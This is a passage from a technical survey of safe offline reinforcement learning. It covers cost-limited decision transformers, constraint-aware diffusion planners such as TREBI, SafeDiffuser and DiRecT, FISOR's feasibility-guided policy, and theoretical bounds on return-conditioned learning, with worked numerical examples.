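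Signal temporal logic, a version of temporal logic for continuous measurements, assigns each trajectory a score called its robustness. The score is positive if the trajectory satisfies the rule and negative if it violates it, and its size is the margin. For the rule "always stay at least 1 metre from the wall", a trajectory that comes no closer than 1.4 metres scores 0.4, and one that comes within 0.7 metres scores −0.3. Like a cost-to-go, the score can be computed in hindsight from the log. But the score for an "always" rule depends on the worst moment, so a controller cannot update it by subtracting a cost at each step.

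### Joining parts of different trajectories

Labels for whole trajectories make stitching difficult. If a vehicle drives well at first and badly later, the label on its early actions also reflects the bad ending. In *GAS*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) try to solve this without returning to temporal-difference learning.

Their method, Goal-Assisted Stitching, or GAS, labels shorter segments as well as whole trajectories. Take a recorded trajectory of four steps with rewards of 3, 1, 4 and 2 and costs of 0, 1, 0 and 1. The action at the first step receives four labels instead of one:

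| Segment from step 1 | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 3 | 0 |
| 2 steps | 4 | 1 |
| 3 steps | 8 | 1 |
| 4 steps | 10 | 2 |

A good beginning can now be identified even if the trajectory later goes wrong. GAS also replaces the transformer with a plain feed-forward network that takes only the current step as input. Without a history tying it to one trajectory, the policy can more easily switch to a better continuation from another.

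GAS gives each segment a random cost target between the segment's actual cost and the maximum in the data. As with the shift in Boundary-to-Region, a low-cost segment becomes an example for every higher limit, but GAS covers a continuous range of limits and does not require retraining for each one.

Two further networks, called goal functions, estimate the best reward attainable from a state within the cost allowance, and the accompanying cost. The policy receives these estimates alongside the user's request, so an unrealistic request has less influence. GAS fits the estimates by expectile regression, which penalises underestimates more heavily than overestimates. This makes them less vulnerable to lucky trajectories than taking the highest recorded reward would. If outcomes of 0 and 10 are equally common and underestimates count nine times as much, the estimate m satisfies 0.9(10 − m) =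 0.1m, so m = 9, compared with an average of 5 and a maximum of 10. If the outcome of 10 were rare, the estimate would be much lower.

GAS can stitch trajectories together only to a limited extent, because each label is a sum over consecutive steps of one recorded trajectory. The goal functions' estimates at the beginning of trajectory A therefore cannot reflect a better ending that occurs only in trajectory B. GAS joins the two when the controller reaches a state that both trajectories visit and chooses B's continuation. A temporal-difference critic can pass the value of B's ending back to A's beginning, but it risks the errors that GAS avoids.

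### Limitations of the Constrained Decision Transformer

Liu and colleagues list several limitations of their method. The transformer needs more computing power than simpler networks, and the method has no rigorous safety guarantee. Poorly chosen targets can still worsen its performance, despite the relabelling. Avoiding violations altogether also remains difficult. Setting the limit to zero leads the model to imitate trajectories without violations, but it can still make errors when imitating them.

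The remaining limitation is that the controller needs immediate readings of reward and cost while it operates. A simulator supplies both at every step, but a real robot needs sensors or software to measure them. If the robot grazes an obstacle and the sensor misses the contact, the allowance stays at 2 when it should fall to 1, and the model acts on a larger allowance than it has left. A delayed reading has the same effect until it arrives. Boundary-to-Region and RCDT update their targets by the same subtraction, so they also need both readings. SaFormer needs only the cost because it predicts a new return target at every step.

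## How a constraint is built into a diffusion planner

A diffusion planner can apply a constraint while it generates a plan. Guidance methods steer the denoising towards plans with a low cost. Projection and barrier methods change the noisy plan at each denoising step so that it meets the constraint or comes closer to meeting it. DiRecT, a planner from 2026, instead applies the constraint to a prediction of the finished plan. Guidance requires the designer to supply recorded costs, while the other methods require an explicit formula for the forbidden region.

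### Guidance by predicted cost

Lin, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning with Real-Time Budget Constraints*, extended Diffuser to cost limits that the user sets at run time. Their method, TREBI, aims at more than an expected-cost constraint, because it asks for the total cost of every trajectory to stay within κ. Consider all the trajectory distributions that stay close to the recorded data and never exceed the limit. The one with the highest expected reward is

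$$q^*(\tau)\ \propto\ \begin{cases} p_{\text{data}}(\tau)\,e^{\alpha R(\tau)} & \text{if } C(\tau)\le\kappa,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where p_data is the distribution of recorded trajectories and α sets the preference for reward. Suppose three trajectories are equally common in the log, with rewards of 50, 70 and 90 and costs of 5, 10 and 30. With κ = 10 and α = 0.02, their new probabilities are 40%, 60% and zero.

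The log can come from controllers that ignored safety, as long as enough of the recorded trajectories stayed within the limit. If only 1% did, a planner that follows only those trajectories has to act very differently from most of the recorded behaviour.

Guidance works with gradients, and a probability that drops abruptly to zero has no useful gradient. TREBI therefore replaces the ban with a penalty and uses the adjusted reward

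$$R(\tau)-n\,\max\{0,\;C(\tau)-\kappa\}.$$

The third trajectory exceeds the limit by 20. With n = 1 its adjusted reward is 70, which makes it as likely as the second. Raising n to 10 lowers its adjusted reward to −110 and its probability to below 2%, but no finite n makes the probability zero.

At each denoising step, TREBI draws the next, cleaner plan from a Gaussian distribution with mean μ + Σg and variance Σ. As in Diffuser, μ is the mean that the network proposes. The push g is

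$$g=\begin{cases}\alpha\,\nabla R(x_s) & \text{if } C(x_s)\le z,\\ \alpha\,\bigl[\nabla R(x_s)-n\,\nabla C(x_s)\bigr] & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Here z is the cost allowance left in the episode, and R and C are learned estimates of total reward and cost, applied to the partly noisy plan x_s. While the predicted cost is within the allowance, the planner adjusts the plan only to increase reward. When the predicted cost exceeds the allowance, the planner also adjusts the plan to reduce cost.

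After each action, TREBI subtracts the cost incurred from z, then divides the remainder by γ because it discounts future costs by that factor at each step. With γ = 0.99, a cost of 1 reduces an allowance of 10 to (10 − 1)/0.99 ≈ 9.1. The limit affects planning only through the comparison with z, so a user can change it mid-episode without retraining.

The switch between the two pushes makes the planner sensitive to errors in C. With an allowance of 4, a predicted cost of 3.9 produces no push against cost, while 4.1 produces the full push. On several tasks, Chen and colleagues found a low and unstable correlation between the predictions of such cost networks and the true total cost.

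A larger n cannot correct a wrong prediction. Lin and colleagues found that raising n improved both safety and reward at first, but an extreme value such as 10,000 made both worse. They attribute the decline to a loss of smoothness, since the approximation behind guided denoising assumes the guidance changes gradually from one plan to the next.

### The limit as a label and the reward as a gradient

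Su and colleagues objected that the Constrained Decision Transformer treats reward and cost as the same kind of input. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory-Constrained Diffusion Planning*, make the same objection to TREBI. Their Trajectory-Constrained Diffusion Planner aims at the distribution

$$q(\tau\mid C(\tau)\le\kappa)\;e^{\beta R(\tau)}$$

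and handles its two factors differently. The cost limit enters as a label, through classifier-free guidance. The reward enters as a gradient from a separate network, through classifier guidance.

The condition on cost is an inequality, so a trajectory with a cost of 5 is a valid example for a limit of 10. A version of Decision Diffuser with a cost label is instead conditioned on a cost of exactly κ and the highest reward attainable at that cost. The user has to know or tune this reward for every limit. The Trajectory-Constrained Diffusion Planner needs only β, which stays the same for all limits.

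To train one model for many limits, Zhang and colleagues relabel the recorded costs-to-go and add augmented examples. They also scale rewards by quantile among trajectories under the same constraint. A single scale for all the data would treat a reward of 50 the same under a limit of 5, where it may be the best available, as under a limit of 30, where it may be poor.

Safe Decoupled Guidance Diffusion, the planner of Chen and colleagues, divides the work in the same way. Its target distribution is

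$$p^*(\tau\mid\kappa)\ \propto\ p_{\text{data}}(\tau)\;\cdot\;\mathbb{1}[C(\tau)\le\kappa]\;\cdot\;e^{\lambda R(\tau)} .$$

The first factor keeps plans close to the recorded behaviour. The second is 1 for a trajectory within the limit and 0 for any other, and the third favours high reward among the trajectories that remain. TREBI has the same target distribution, so the two planners differ in how they try to sample from it.

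The middle factor has no useful gradient, because its logarithm is 0 for every trajectory within the limit and minus infinity for the rest. Adding noise smooths this boundary, so a network trained on noisy versions of the trajectories within κ can learn a smooth direction towards them, called the score. A noisy plan becomes more probable as it moves in this direction. Up to a scale factor, the score is the negative of the noise that the network predicts.

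At each denoising step the planner uses the combined score

$$(1+w)\,s_\theta(x_s,\kappa)\;-\;w\,s_\theta(x_s,\varnothing)\;+\;\lambda\,\nabla \hat R(x_s).$$

The first two terms are classifier-free guidance with the cost limit as the label, and w sets the strength of that guidance. The last term is a gradient that pushes the plan towards higher reward. When Chen and colleagues instead used reward as the label and took the gradient from cost, the planner exceeded the cost limit on all five tasks they tried.

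A reward gradient can still undo the effect of the label. In many logs the most rewarding trajectories are also costly, as when a robot earns reward for speed and incurs costs for speeding. A network that learns reward from such data pushes the plan towards both. Chen and colleagues therefore change the reward that this network learns to predict, a step they call Feasible Trajectory Relabeling:

$$\hat R(\tau)=R(\tau)+r_{\text{us}}\,h_f(\tau),\qquad r_{\text{us}}<0 .$$

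The indicator h_f is 1 if the trajectory incurs any cost in the first f steps, which the planner carries out before it replans, and 0 otherwise. Costs after step f add no penalty.

The penalty should place every trajectory with an early cost below every trajectory without one. If the reward per step lies between r_min and r_max, and plans have L steps, this requires

$$r_{\text{us}}<-\,(r_{\max}-r_{\min})\,\frac{1-\gamma^{L}}{1-\gamma}.$$

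For rewards between 0 and 1, plans of 32 steps and γ = 0.99, the penalty must be below −27.5.

This penalty does not depend on the user's limit. The reward gradient is the same whether the user allows a total cost of 40 or 1, and it steers plans away from any early cost. This favours safety over reward. The penalty lowers the total cost only if plans that avoid early costs tend to have lower costs overall, an assumption made in the accompanying analysis.

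### Projection at every denoising step

Guidance makes unsafe plans less likely but does not exclude them. Christopher, Baek and Fioretto (2024), in *Constrained Synthesis with Projected Diffusion Models*, instead move the noisy sample to the nearest allowed point after every update. For a set S of allowed plans, this operation is the projection

$$P_S(x)=\arg\min_{y\in S}\|y-x\|^2,$$

and the update is

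$$x\ \leftarrow\ P_S\!\left(x+\eta_s\,s_\theta(x,s)+\sqrt{2\eta_s}\,\epsilon\right),$$

where η_s is a step size and ε is fresh noise. The sampler repeats the update several times at each noise level before it goes on to the next. If every position must be at most 1, projection is simple clipping, and a position of 1.3 becomes 1. Obstacles and limits on speed usually require an optimisation program to find the nearest allowed plan.

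Projecting only once, after the diffusion model finishes, would take less computation, but Christopher and colleagues argue against it because the final correction doesn't use what the model has learned and can move the result far from the recorded data. If projection moves one position out of an obstacle early on, later denoising steps can still adjust the neighbouring positions to match. After a single projection at the end, nothing smooths the result unless the optimisation also includes smoothness.

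Their theory assumes that the allowed set is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two allowed points is also allowed. The space around an obstacle is not convex. Suppose two neighbouring waypoints lie inside a round obstacle, one just left of its centre and one just right. Projection moves them to opposite sides, so the path between them crosses the obstacle. Later denoising steps may repair this, and the method also worked on non-convex problems in experiments, but the theory does not cover such cases.

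### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function limits how fast a system may approach the edge of the safe region. Take a robot on a line that must not pass a wall at x = 1, and let b(x) = 1 − x be its distance from the wall. The robot is safe while b(x) ≥ 0, but this inequality alone places no limit on its speed just before impact. A barrier condition adds one:

$$\frac{db}{dt}\ \ge\ -a\,b(x),\qquad a>0 .$$

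The distance b shrinks as fast as the robot approaches the wall, so the condition caps the approach speed at a(1 − x). With a = 2, the cap is 1 at x = 0.5, 0.2 at x = 0.9, and 0 at the wall. If the robot is already past the wall, at x = 1.2, the cap is −0.4, so it must move back at a speed of at least 0.4. A robot that starts on the safe side and always satisfies the condition stays on that side.

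More generally, b can be any differentiable function that is non-negative on the safe states and negative elsewhere. An increasing function of b that is zero at zero can replace the product a·b. At every safe state, at least one available action must satisfy the condition, since otherwise the system could reach a state with no permitted action.

Engineers often use the condition as a filter that replaces a controller's proposed action with the closest action that satisfies the condition. *CoBL-Diffusion* (2024), which uses barrier functions in a diffusion planner for robots, describes growing interest in such filters for learned controllers.

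Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *SafeDiffuser*, apply the barrier condition to the denoising process instead of the robot's motion. Time now runs over denoising steps, and speed is the change that a step makes to a state in the plan. Let v be the change that ordinary denoising proposes for the whole plan. SafeDiffuser finds the closest change u that satisfies the condition at every planned state x_k:

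$$\min_{u}\ \|u-v\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \nabla b(x_k)\cdot u_k+a\,b(x_k)\ \ge 0\ \ \text{for all } k .$$

This is a quadratic program, a standard kind of optimisation problem with fast solvers.

The plan starts as noise, so many of its states begin in the forbidden region. Suppose one is at 1.4, the wall is at 1, and a = 0.5 per denoising step. The condition then requires a change of −0.2 or lower. If ordinary denoising would change the state by only −0.05, SafeDiffuser changes it by −0.2 instead, moving it to 1.2. SafeDiffuser would leave a change of −0.3 as it is. A state that only just satisfies the condition at each step moves from 1.4 to 1.2, 1.1 and 1.05, halving the violation each time. It approaches the wall but doesn't reach it unless noise or the network's own changes carry it across.

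Once a planned state is on the safe side, the condition keeps it there, but this can also keep it apart from the rest of the plan. Suppose noise puts one waypoint to the left of an obstacle while the others go round the right. The condition rules out the direct route to the others, through the obstacle, so the waypoint can remain stuck on the left. Xiao and colleagues call this a local trap and give two remedies.

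The first relaxes the condition early in denoising:

$$\nabla b(x_k)\cdot u_k+a\,b(x_k)-w_s\,r_k\ \ge 0 .$$

The solver chooses the relaxation r_k, with a penalty of r_k² in its objective, and the weight w_s falls to zero by the end. For their maze tests, Xiao and colleagues added 50 denoising steps to the usual 256, enforcing the full condition throughout the added steps so that the plan could stabilize.

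The other remedy tightens the constraint gradually. It requires b(x_k) ≥ γ_k(s), where the threshold γ_k starts no higher than the initial value of b and rises to zero. For a waypoint that begins at b = −3, the thresholds might be −3, −2, −1 and finally 0, so the waypoint can pass through the obstacle while the threshold is low.

In every version, b must be a differentiable formula. For an elliptical obstacle it can be

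$$b(x,y)=\left(\frac{x-x_0}{a_x}\right)^2+\left(\frac{y-y_0}{a_y}\right)^2-1,$$

where (x₀, y₀) is the centre and a_x and a_y are the half-widths. The formula can also include speed. For a hopping robot under a low roof, Xiao and colleagues require the height of the head plus a multiple of its upward speed to stay below the roof, which leaves more room when the robot jumps fast.

### Multipliers that change during denoising

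Zhang, Papachristodoulou and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Diffusers for Safe Planning and Control*, add constraints to an already trained planner in three ways. Write the constraint as g(x) ≤ 0, so that g is positive when a plan violates it. The projected version takes an ordinary denoising step and then moves to the nearest allowed plan:

$$x_{s-1}=P_S\!\left(x_s+\tfrac{\beta_s}{2}\nabla\log p(x_s)+\sqrt{\beta_s}\,\epsilon\right),$$

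where ∇log p is the score and β_s sets the size of the step.

The primal–dual version replaces the projection with a Lagrange multiplier λ, a price on violations. Earlier offline methods adjust such a price during training, whereas here it changes from one denoising step to the next:

$$x_{s-1}=x_s+\tfrac{\beta_s}{2}\bigl[\nabla\log p(x_s)-\lambda_s\nabla g(x_s)\bigr]+\sqrt{\beta_s}\,\epsilon,$$

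$$\lambda_{s-1}=\max\{0,\ \lambda_s+\eta\,\bar g_s\}.$$

Here ḡ_s is the average of g over the sampled plans. This version needs only the gradient of g and doesn't require solving an optimisation program, but a short denoising process allows few updates for the multiplier to reach the right value.

The augmented Lagrangian version reacts sooner. It adds a penalty on the square of the violation, with a weight ρ_s that grows by a constant factor at each step. Once one eliminates an auxiliary variable from the published rule, it amounts to replacing λ_s in the plan update with

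$$\max\{0,\ \lambda_s+\rho_s\,\bar g_s\},$$

which also becomes the next λ. Suppose the price starts at zero, ρ_s = 5, and a position of 1.2 violates a limit of 1. Then g = 0.2, and the augmented version applies a price of 5 × 0.2 = 1 at once. The primal–dual version applies none at this step and raises the price only for the next.

An average of g can hide violations, because a safe plan with g = −1 cancels an unsafe one with g = 1. To constrain individual plans, Zhang and colleagues propose averaging only the positive part of g, or a smooth approximation to it. The approximation, g/(1 + e^(−g)), is about −0.27 at g = −1 and 0.73 at g = 1, so safe plans can still offset part of a violation.

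The versions also produce different plans. In a small test that excluded a disc from a two-dimensional Gaussian distribution, projected samples gathered along the edge of the disc, while samples from the other two versions spread out more. A plan on the edge satisfies the constraint but leaves no margin for error when the robot carries it out.

Constrained Diffusers can also use a barrier function between successive moments of the plan. If h is the margin from the forbidden region, it requires

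$$h(x_{t+1})\ \ge\ (1-\alpha)\,h(x_t),\qquad 0<\alpha\le 1 .$$

If a wall is at 1, the robot is at 0.5 and α = 0.3, the margin may shrink from 0.5 to 0.35 and then to 0.245, so the next two planned positions are at most 0.65 and 0.755. This condition limits how the robot approaches the wall, unlike SafeDiffuser's, which applies to how the planner revises the plan. An inverse dynamics model then supplies the action, as in Decision Diffuser.

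Another way to combine diffusion with control theory is to have a conventional planner correct the diffusion model's plan. The usual choice is model predictive control, which optimises a short plan against a model of the system, carries out the beginning and then optimises again. Sayar, Daş and colleagues (2026) point out in *D-SafeMPC* that a poor starting plan from the diffusion model can keep this optimisation from finding any safe solution. Their planner therefore runs the optimisation at each denoising step. It also guides the denoising with barrier functions for safety and Lyapunov functions, which measure progress towards the goal.

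### Correcting the predicted clean plan

A robot carries out only the finished plan, so the noisy intermediate plans need not obey the constraint. *DiRecT* (Giaretta, Li and Azizan, 2026) argues that forcing them to obey it interferes with what the diffusion model has learned and produces worse plans.

Adding noise to a safe position can push it past the limit. Suppose positions must be at most 1 and the true position is 0.9. At the noise level where ᾱ_s = 0.25, the noisy value is 0.45 + 0.87ε, which exceeds 1 when ε is above about 0.64, or 26% of the time. The network was trained on many such values and learned to turn them back into safe positions. Projection clips them all to 1, so the network receives a cluster of values at the boundary that was absent from its training data.

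The objection is strongest at high noise. Near the end of denoising, the noisy plan is almost the same as the finished one, so constraining it is nearly the same as constraining the finished plan. The objection also applies less to SafeDiffuser, which lets the plan violate the constraint early in denoising. However, Giaretta and colleagues argue that even relaxed methods restrict the noisy plan and can require careful tuning.

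DiRecT starts from the optimal control problem of finding the smallest total push during denoising that makes the finished plan satisfy the constraint. Solving this exactly is impractical because each early push affects the result through many later passes of the network. DiRecT instead predicts the finished plan at every step, using the following loop.

1. Take an ordinary denoising step from x_s to a proposal x̄.

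2. Predict the clean plan by removing all the noise that the network estimates in the proposal:

$$\tilde x_0=\frac{\bar x-\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_{s-1}}\;\epsilon_\theta(\bar x,s-1)}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_{s-1}}} .$$

3. Find an allowed plan close to this prediction:

$$x_0^*=\arg\min_{y\in S}\ \lambda J(y)+\omega_s\|y-\tilde x_0\|^2 .$$

4. Shift the noisy proposal by the same correction, scaled to the current noise level:

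$$x_{s-1}=\bar x+\sqrt{\bar\alpha_{s-1}}\,(x_0^*-\tilde x_0).$$

J is an optional extra objective, such as keeping the path short, and ω_s depends on the noise schedule. Without J, the third step projects the predicted clean plan onto the set of allowed plans. At the last denoising step, DiRecT returns x₀*, so the plan satisfies the constraint whenever the solver finds an allowed solution.

The shift in the fourth step assumes that the estimated noise stays the same when the noisy plan moves a little. This approximation avoids running the network inside the optimisation, but the next pass through the loop has to correct any error.

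The predicted clean plan can also be misleading early in denoising, because it approximates an average of all the plans that could have produced the noisy one. If half of those plans pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, their average may run through it, even though each plan is safe. The optimisation then pushes the plan to one side before denoising has determined the route. In their maze tests, Giaretta and colleagues ran the optimisation only in the second half of the 32 denoising steps, which avoids the noisiest predictions. They also applied their version of the projection method only in the second half.

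### One position by hand

A single position that must be at most 1 shows how the methods differ. Suppose an ordinary denoising step has reached a noise level with ᾱ = 0.64, so the noisy value is 0.8 times the clean position plus 0.6 times the noise.

In the first case, the noisy position is 1.1 and the network estimates the noise as 0.7. The predicted clean position is (1.1 − 0.6 × 0.7)/0.8 = 0.85, which is safe. In the second case, the noisy position is 0.9 and the estimated noise is −0.1. The predicted clean position is (0.9 + 0.06)/0.8 = 1.2, which is unsafe.

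In this example, guidance uses an accurate cost predictor and pushes the noisy position down by 0.1 whenever it predicts a violation. The noise estimates stay fixed so that the effect on the clean position is easy to work out.

| Method | Noisy 1.1, predicted clean 0.85 | Noisy 0.9, predicted clean 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance | no change | noisy 0.80, clean 1.075 |
| Projection of the noisy position | noisy 1.00, clean 0.725 | no change |
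| Correction of the clean prediction | no change | noisy 0.74, clean 1.00 |

Guidance moves the unsafe position in the right direction but not far enough. Stronger guidance would have met the limit here, but the right strength varies from case to case, and with an inaccurate predictor, guidance might not have moved the position at all. Projection moves the position that would have been safe anyway and leaves the unsafe one alone, because it checks only the noisy value. It will correct the violation at a later step, when less noise remains.

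The correction first moves the clean prediction from 1.2 to the limit of 1. It then shifts the noisy position by 0.8 × (1 − 1.2) = −0.16, from 0.9 to 0.74. The new prediction is (0.74 + 0.06)/0.8 = 1.

### What each method must know in advance

| Method | Needed in advance | What can change without retraining |
|---|---|---|
| TREBI | recorded costs, to train a cost predictor | the cost limit |
| Trajectory-Constrained Diffusion Planner | recorded costs, as labels | the cost limit |
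| Safe Decoupled Guidance Diffusion | recorded costs, as labels and for relabelling rewards | the cost limit |
| Projected diffusion | a formula for the allowed set and a way to find its nearest point | the allowed set |
| SafeDiffuser | a differentiable formula for the safe region | the safe region |
| Constrained Diffusers | a formula for the constraint, differentiable in the multiplier versions | the constraint |
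| DiRecT | a formula for the allowed set that an optimiser can handle | the allowed set and any further objective |

A cost label can record something that nobody knows how to write as a formula, such as a passenger's complaint about a rough ride. The three guidance methods can learn from such labels and work with a limit on the total cost. But the recorded costs don't account for a new pillar placed in the room. The other methods can add the pillar to the constraint at run time if its location is known and the plan includes the robot's position.

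A formula constrains the plan, but the robot may not follow that plan. SafeDiffuser checks the planned states only at discrete time steps, so the path between two safe waypoints can still pass through the corner of an obstacle. Xiao and colleagues leave this problem to a lower-level controller with its own barrier functions. A plan can also include a movement that the robot cannot make.

Giaretta and colleagues reduce this second problem by fitting a simple model of the motion to the log. The model predicts the next state as

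$$x_{t+1}=A\,x_t+B\,u_t+c,$$

where u_t is the action, and they require the plan to satisfy this equation exactly at every step. The finished plan is then consistent with the fitted model, though real motion may still differ from the model.

### FISOR and the largest safe region

A diffusion policy has no planned states to check. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning with Feasibility-Guided Diffusion Model* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2024) puts the constraint into the policy's training instead. Its method, FISOR, aims to satisfy a hard constraint rather than limit total cost.

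A state can satisfy the constraint and still make a later violation unavoidable. A car travelling at high speed 5 metres from a barrier has not hit anything, but it may be unable to stop in time. FISOR therefore tries to find the largest feasible region, the set of all states from which some policy can avoid future violations.

Let h(s) be positive when state s violates the constraint and zero or negative otherwise. The feasible value of a state is

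$$V_h(s)=\min_{\pi}\ \max_{t}\ h(s_t),$$

the worst value of h along the way if the controller acts as safely as possible. The state is feasible if V_h(s) ≤ 0. This idea comes from reachability analysis, a branch of control theory.

To learn these values from the log, FISOR looks one step ahead. Let s′ be the state that follows action a, and let m be the larger of V_h(s′) and h(s). The value of the action is then

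$$Q_h(s,a)=\gamma\,m+(1-\gamma)\,h(s),$$

with γ slightly below 1. Suppose the car is 5 metres clear of the barrier, so h = −5. Accelerating leads to a state with V_h = 2, and braking leads to one with V_h = −1. With γ close to 1, the action values are about 2 and −1. FISOR rules out accelerating because a collision would become unavoidable, even though the car is still clear of the barrier.

The value of a state should be the lowest value among its actions, but a search over all actions would include some that are not in the log, and their estimates are unreliable. FISOR instead uses expectile regression on the recorded actions, as GAS does for its goal functions, but weighted towards low values. The region FISOR finds therefore depends on the log. If the log has no example of a car braking in time from some state, FISOR may treat that state as one from which the car cannot stay safe.

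The value V_h can be well below zero for a safe state, so a small estimation error need not make that state look unsafe. A simpler approach would call a state feasible when its expected future cost is zero. Because ordinary costs are never negative, every safe state would then sit exactly on the boundary, and even a small overestimate would make it look unsafe.

FISOR then trains the diffusion policy by weighted imitation. The weight of a recorded action is

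$$w(s,a)=\begin{cases}e^{\alpha_1 A_r(s,a)}\;\mathbb{1}[Q_h(s,a)\le 0] & \text{if } V_h(s)\le 0,\\[2pt] e^{-\alpha_2 A_h(s,a)} & \text{if } V_h(s)>0.\end{cases}$$

The advantage A_r is the action's estimated reward value minus that of the state, and A_h is the same difference for the feasible values. Inside the feasible region, FISOR gives zero weight to actions that lead out of it and more weight to those with higher reward among the rest. Outside the region, where a violation is predicted whatever the controller does, the weight ignores reward and is larger for actions that keep the violation small. This weight multiplies the usual squared error in the predicted noise, so the policy needs no guidance at run time.

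The policy generates 16 candidate actions and takes the one with the lowest Q_h. This makes the policy more cautious, because it ignores reward when choosing among the candidates, even when all 16 are safe.

FISOR has no adjustable cost limit, unlike TREBI and Safe Decoupled Guidance Diffusion, which take one as an input. A user therefore cannot choose to allow, for example, ten violating steps in exchange for a faster robot. FISOR's constraint is also fixed in the trained networks, so a new obstacle requires new labels and new training, unless the state already describes the obstacles and the log contains similar ones.

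## What the mathematical guarantees cover

A Decision Transformer learns which actions preceded a given outcome in the log. When chance affects outcomes, a good outcome can follow a bad action, and the model then learns to repeat that action.

In an example task with a single decision, a safe action gives a reward of 1 and a cost of 0. A risky action gives a reward of 2, with a cost of 0 nine times in ten and 10 otherwise. A user asks for a reward of 2 and a cost of 0. Every recorded episode with that outcome contains the risky action, so a model that has learned the recorded data perfectly always chooses it for this request. The expected cost is then 1, not the 0 the user asked for, because one episode in ten has a cost of 10.

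A larger log does not help, because episodes where the risky action went wrong are labelled (2, 10) and so do not make that action less likely when the request is (2, 0). The relabelling in the Constrained Decision Transformer does not help either, because it treats the lucky episodes as the best safe ones. Asking for (1, 0) would produce the safe action, but the labels do not show which request is reliable.

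In an episode of 20 such decisions, a model that always took the risk would have only a 12% chance of incurring no cost, and its average total cost would be 20. A method with accurate value estimates would assign the risky action an expected cost of 1 and reject it under a limit of 0.5.

### When conditioning on an outcome works

Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, analysed the whole class of methods that learn actions from recorded outcomes. With unlimited data and a network that can represent any policy, such a method learns

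$$\pi(a\mid s)=\beta(a\mid s)\,\frac{P_\beta(z\mid s,a)}{P_\beta(z\mid s)},$$

where β is the policy that produced the log and z is the requested outcome. The learned policy is the old one, reweighted towards actions that often led to z. In the example, the risky action led to (2, 0) with probability 0.9 and the safe action never did. The model therefore always takes the risky action, however rare that action is in the log.

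Their main theorem concerns requests for reward alone, in episodes of H steps with a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. It has three assumptions:

- Coverage: from every starting state, at least a fraction α of recorded episodes achieve the requested return.
- Near-determinism: in every state, each action leads to one particular reward and next state with probability at least 1 − ε.
- Consistency: the requested return falls at each step by the reward just received, as it does in the usual run-time loop.

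The average return then falls short of the request by at most

$$\varepsilon\left(\frac{1}{\alpha}+2\right)H^2 .$$

The H² arises because a chance event can occur at any of H steps and can change the total return by as much as H. The 1/α arises because some recorded episodes may match the requested return through luck. Suppose 5% of recorded episodes match the request, and a lucky event that occurs in 1% of episodes can also produce a match. Lucky episodes could then make up a fifth of the examples the model learns from. If the system is deterministic, ε is zero and so is the shortfall, so the ideal model achieves any return that the log contains from every starting state.

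Choosing a better target does not always solve the problem. Brandfonbrener and colleagues give an example with two actions and a reward of either 0 or 1. With the example's parameter ε set to 0.01, the good action succeeds 99% of the time, but the logged policy takes it only 1% of the time. The rest of the time it takes the bad action, which succeeds 1% of the time. Each action therefore accounts for half of the recorded successes. A model asked for a reward of 1 picks each action half the time and so succeeds 50% of the time, compared with 99% if it always picked the good action. The only other target in the data is 0, which gives a worse result.

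*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) proves exactly when a request is reliable. Again assuming unlimited data and a perfect model, the policy always achieves a goal if and only if knowing that an episode achieved it gives no extra information about how the system responded to the actions. The request for (2, 0) in the one-decision example fails this condition, because learning that an episode ended with (2, 0) lowers the probability of an accident from 10% to zero. The paper also notes that the standard robot simulations and Atari games are deterministic or nearly so, which means most tests do not reveal the problem.

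With a finite log, imperfect learning adds a further error. Brandfonbrener and colleagues bound it by a term that shrinks with the fourth root of the number of samples, so halving that term takes 16 times as much data. The term also grows with 1/α, and α can be tiny even in a deterministic task. In their four-state example, the logged policy takes the rewarding actions so rarely that learning to prefer the right first action takes on the order of 10^(H/2) samples, which is ten billion for an episode of 20 steps. A method that learns values from single transitions avoids this because the log only has to cover the individual transitions, not whole successful episodes.

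These methods also provably cannot, in general, stitch together parts of different episodes. In the example used to prove this, episodes from one starting state reach a junction but always make the wrong move there, while episodes from another starting state pass through the same junction and make the right move. The data contain no success from the first starting state, so under the usual way of setting targets the model never achieves one from there, even with unlimited data. A network could in principle extrapolate to the missing combination, but the theory doesn't guarantee this.

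### Conditioning on average outcomes

ESPER, a method from Paster and colleagues, replaces each trajectory's return with the average return of a cluster of similar trajectories, then trains the policy on those averages. It first trains one network to sort the trajectories into clusters and a second to predict the system's next state. Training changes the clusters so that knowing a trajectory's cluster does not help with this prediction. The clusters should then reflect the controller's actions rather than luck.

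In the one-decision example, ideal clusters applied to both reward and cost would label every risky episode (2, 1) and every safe episode (1, 0). A request for (1, 0) would then produce the safe action, and a request for (2, 0) would no longer match any episode in the data.

ESPER was more reliable than conditioning on the episode's own return in three games that involved chance or random opponents. On a scale where 1 is the best possible average, ESPER scored 1.00 on a gambling task, 0.99 on Connect Four and 0.81 on the puzzle game 2048, compared with −0.02, 0.80 and 0.57 for the other method. These tests had no cost limit. Averages are also suitable only for a constraint on expected cost. For example, an action that incurs a cost of 10 one time in ten is labelled (2, 1), and a user who must never incur a cost of 10 cannot tell from that label that the action might do so.

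### The bound for reward and cost together

Bai and colleagues extend the theorem of Brandfonbrener and colleagues to requests for a return and a cost. The assumptions are the same, except that α is now the fraction of episodes that match both numbers, and near-determinism applies to costs too. With a requested cost F_C and an actual expected cost J_C, the printed result is

$$\mathbb{E}[F_C]-J_C\ \le\ K\,\varepsilon\left(\frac{1}{\alpha}+2\right)H^2,$$

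with K a constant, and there is a matching inequality for reward.

This inequality limits how far the cost can fall below the request, so it doesn't guarantee safety. If a user requests a cost of 10 and the policy incurs 200, the left side is −190 and the inequality holds. A safety guarantee would need an upper bound on J_C − F_C, the amount by which the cost exceeds the request.

The appendix proves only the reward half of the theorem and describes the cost half as analogous. The proof bounds the probability that an episode misses its target at all, then multiplies by the largest possible miss. This works for misses in either direction, so it also covers costs above the target, and the theorem should hold with an absolute value on the left if costs are scaled to at most 1 per step.

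Even with that correction, the bound is very loose. The table gives the expression before the constant K, for episodes of 200 steps.

| Chance of deviation per step, ε | Coverage, α | ε(1/α + 2)H² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.05 | 880 |
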